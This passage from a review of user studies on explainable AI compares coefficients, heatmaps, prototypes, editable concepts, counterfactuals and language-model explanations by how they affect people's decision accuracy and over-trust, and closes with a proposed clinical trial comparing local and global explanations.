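- Deciding: they make the final decision, and researchers compare their accuracy with and without the explanation.
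- Correcting the model: they change part of the explanation, and researchers check whether the output improves.

One format can meet one of these needs but not another. Suppose a model prices flats by adding up several amounts, including $350,000 for each bathroom. Anyone who reads this can predict how a third bathroom will change the price. But to notice that the result is absurd for a one-bedroom flat, they must also look at the flat and know something about housing. A highlight on "stale" lets a reader check one beer rating quickly, but doesn't help much in predicting how the model would rate a beer that smells of pears. Concept scores give the user something to correct, which a highlight usually doesn't.

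Some of the studies below used post-hoc explanations. These can look the same on a screen as built-in ones, so the results are still evidence about which formats people can use.

### Simple models with visible workings

The flat-pricing model comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which used it in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of flats in New York. Four groups used a linear model with either two or eight features, and saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. A fifth group had no model. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for all but one of the test flats, so the four groups with a model differed almost only in what they saw of it.

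People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box (p = 0.5). On ordinary flats the model was more accurate than the participants, so following its predictions would have helped them.

The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model's price was far too high. People who saw the coefficients corrected it less than people who saw a black box (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same results.

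Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the flat. In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every flat before they saw any model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 people, some participants saw a message that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those who saw the message corrected the price more, and seeing the coefficients no longer made a significant difference. So a designer can probably avoid the harm by asking for the user's own estimate first or flagging unusual cases.

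A model's size also affects how well people can follow it. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients did worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating ordinary prices. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to run readable models by hand and to work out how a small change in the input would affect the output. Participants' accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. Both results support Rudin's preference for sparse models.

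People can predict a model's outputs well without understanding it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 23 of the people who received fully correct explanations predicted at least 80% of an AI's outputs. Only 12 of those 23 could state the rule behind the outputs, and nine stated a wrong one.

### Heatmaps against prototypes

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared four methods of explaining bird classifiers in 19 studies with 50 people each. GradCAM is a post-hoc method that highlights the regions behind an ordinary network's prediction. BagNet has a built-in heatmap because it scores small regions of the image and adds up the scores. The other two methods were ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges comparisons with prototypes in a decision tree.

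In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible species, without the names, and chose the correct species. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time in this second task.

| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct species chosen from four |
|---|---|---|---|
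| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

The last column covers only photographs the model classified correctly. On those it misclassified, people chose the correct species 26.4% of the time with GradCAM and 32.0% with BagNet.

The best method depends on the task. GradCAM was the most useful for picking out the correct species when the model was right, but people who saw its explanations accepted wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. With ProtoPNet, people accepted right predictions about 20 points more often than wrong ones. People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method, but no group judged predictions without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much of this trust the explanations caused.

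Even an exact explanation can be hard to read. BagNet always predicts the species with the strongest heatmap, but even when it was right, people who tried to identify its prediction from the heatmaps for four species succeeded only 50.4% of the time.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that Kim and colleagues hid the prototypes' similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class, so participants did not follow the models' real procedure. Kim and colleagues had simplified the displays because pilot participants found the full versions overwhelming. ProtoTree, for instance, has 511 decision points. The results therefore apply to simplified prototype explanations, and the full ones might have done better or worse.

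Participants still valued explanations. On average, they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, or 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses. People may therefore give up accuracy for explanations that do little to help them spot errors.

Prototypes had more encouraging results in a small study, where they helped people anticipate an AI's failures without making them more confident overall. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared 25 people who saw prototypes for an AI that drove a simulated racing car with 25 who saw no explanation.

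### Concepts that people can edit

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested concept bottlenecks with 705 people. About half sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and the others told two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten cases, eight of which the model classified correctly.

| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
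|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Adding concepts to the label did not significantly improve overall performance on either task. But on emails the model misclassified, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label (p = 0.047). This is some evidence that a built-in explanation can reduce over-trust, although the sparrow study found no such significant difference.

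About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Those who edited them on the sparrow task reached 86%, significantly more than the 79% with labels alone (p = 0.049). More careful people may have been more likely to edit, although on emails the people who edited did no better than the label-only group. Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts help most when the task feels difficult and the concepts are easy to check. A sparrow's striped chest is easier to check than an email's "operational tone", which is a matter of opinion.

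People correct concepts less thoroughly than the program Koh and colleagues used. On the sparrow task, people changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correct ones.

Even good corrections to a model's concepts may not improve its predictions. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave concept bottlenecks to 12 people with expertise in dermatology, who diagnosed skin images, and to 104 people who played blackjack. The dermatologists' edits often made the concepts more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's diagnoses, perhaps because the model weighted the concepts differently from a doctor. In blackjack, seeing concepts raised players' accuracy from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one, though each of these groups had only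 13 people. Editing the concepts produced no further significant gain.

### Rules, examples and sentences

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to approve or reject eight loan applications with no AI, with an AI's prediction alone, or with a prediction and one kind of explanation: similar examples, feature weights, rules, or counterfactuals, which state what change would reverse the prediction. No explanation format improved accuracy at the study's threshold of p < 0.01. Counterfactuals came closest, with 1.48 times the odds of a correct decision (p = 0.015), which would raise a person's accuracy from 60% to about 69%, for example. Yet people rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than feature weights, so ratings are a poor guide to which format works.

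People's confidence is also a poor guide to whether an explanation helps them. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), people who received rules scored 2.27 out of 4 before seeing them and 2.23 afterwards, but became more confident.

A gain in accuracy doesn't prove that people used an explanation's content. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to detect deceptive texts. Showing them similar examples or LIME heatmaps improved their accuracy, but so did showing them heatmaps that highlighted random words. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more closely.

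Explanations written as sentences can be especially persuasive. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard yes-or-no questions together with a language model's answers. Some answers came with a written explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both. The table shows how often people answered correctly.

| Model's answer | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
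|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree more with the model, even when it was wrong. Sources helped whether the model was right or wrong, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Based on these results, sources alone work best if the model is right less than about 57% of the time, and sources with an explanation work best above that. The questions were unusually hard, so this threshold would differ with other questions.

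Some explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by population figures that put the share at about half. Consistent explanations were more misleading, with people answering correctly 16.7% of the time, compared with 30.3% when the explanation was inconsistent.

Developers can train explanations to help people decide. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this by asking people to tell human writing from AI writing. Its method trained a simulator on people's actual decisions and used it to improve the explanations. With the improved explanations, people got 63.8% right, compared with 50.2% from the text alone and between 51.2% and 55.2% with five other kinds of explanation. Language models are a poor substitute for people in these tests.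 Training the simulator on a language model's decisions instead gave only 55.2%, and with the original explanations, a language model playing the participant scored 76.4% while people scored close to chance.

### The whole model or one prediction?

The main argument for global explanations is that they reveal systematic faults before anyone uses the model, as the asthma curve did, but they can hinder people who are judging a single case. Both effects appeared in the flat-pricing experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the three-bathroom flat after seeing from the coefficients that the model overvalued bathrooms. Participants who saw the same coefficients while pricing one flat at a time corrected the error less than participants who didn't see them.

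Local explanations suit someone who wants to contest one decision. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts assessed explanations of a loan refusal against the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They preferred the local explanations because they found them clearer. But their answers were much the same whether the refusal was correct or mistaken, so the study doesn't show that local explanations help applicants overturn mistakes.

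There is little direct evidence on whether global or local explanations help people more. In *Best of both worlds* (2021), 78 people guessed whether an image classifier would output "zebra". They were right 69% of the time with no explanation, 65% with a global explanation in terms of concepts, and 82% with both global and local explanations. No group saw only local explanations, so these may have produced the whole gain. *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023) compared the two types separately. People made more errors about which features mattered with global explanations than with local ones, yet many preferred the global ones.

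Results also vary with the task. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), global explanations helped in tasks such as judging the risk of reoffending, where people wanted to know the effect of each variable, but they only added work where people could check a prediction by reading a text.

The evidence best supports giving people local explanations while they make decisions and global explanations when they audit the model. The evidence for using global explanations in audits comes mostly from cases like the asthma curve, which had no comparison group.

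### A trial of scope

None of these studies gave separate groups local and global explanations of the same model, then asked each group to find a systematic fault and contest individual decisions. Franklin (2022), in *The Influence of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposes part of such a trial. Doctors would look for pneumonia on X-rays with no AI, with AI alone, with a local explanation or with a global one, then repeat the task two weeks later without AI. Franklin suggests that local explanations mainly influence the decision at hand, while global ones may teach people something lasting. The retest would check this, but the doctors would not be asked to find faults in the model, and no group would get both kinds of explanation.

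An additive model would be better suited to the comparison, because its curves and its table of contributions for one patient come from the same calculation. Researchers could plant a fault like the asthma effect and randomly assign clinicians to see predictions alone, the contributions, the curves, or both. A fifth group would see random contributions, to measure the effect of simply having something to read. With equal time, every group would do four things:

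1. Look for patterns in the model that would be unsafe to act on.
2. Judge 20 patients, including some whom the model gets wrong.
3. Write an objection to one wrong prediction, which independent experts would check for the right reason.
4. Propose a correction, which researchers would apply and test on new patients.

A group given only local explanations can find the fault only if it sees an affected patient. In a sample of 20 patients, the chance of seeing at least one affected patient is 88% if the fault affects one patient in ten, but only 18% if it affects one in a hundred. The trial should therefore plant a common fault in one version of the model and a rare one in another.

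If 30% of one group and 60% of another found the fault, about 40 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% would take nearly 400 per group. Recruiting that many people is feasible online but difficult with doctors, so a first trial could reliably detect only large differences.
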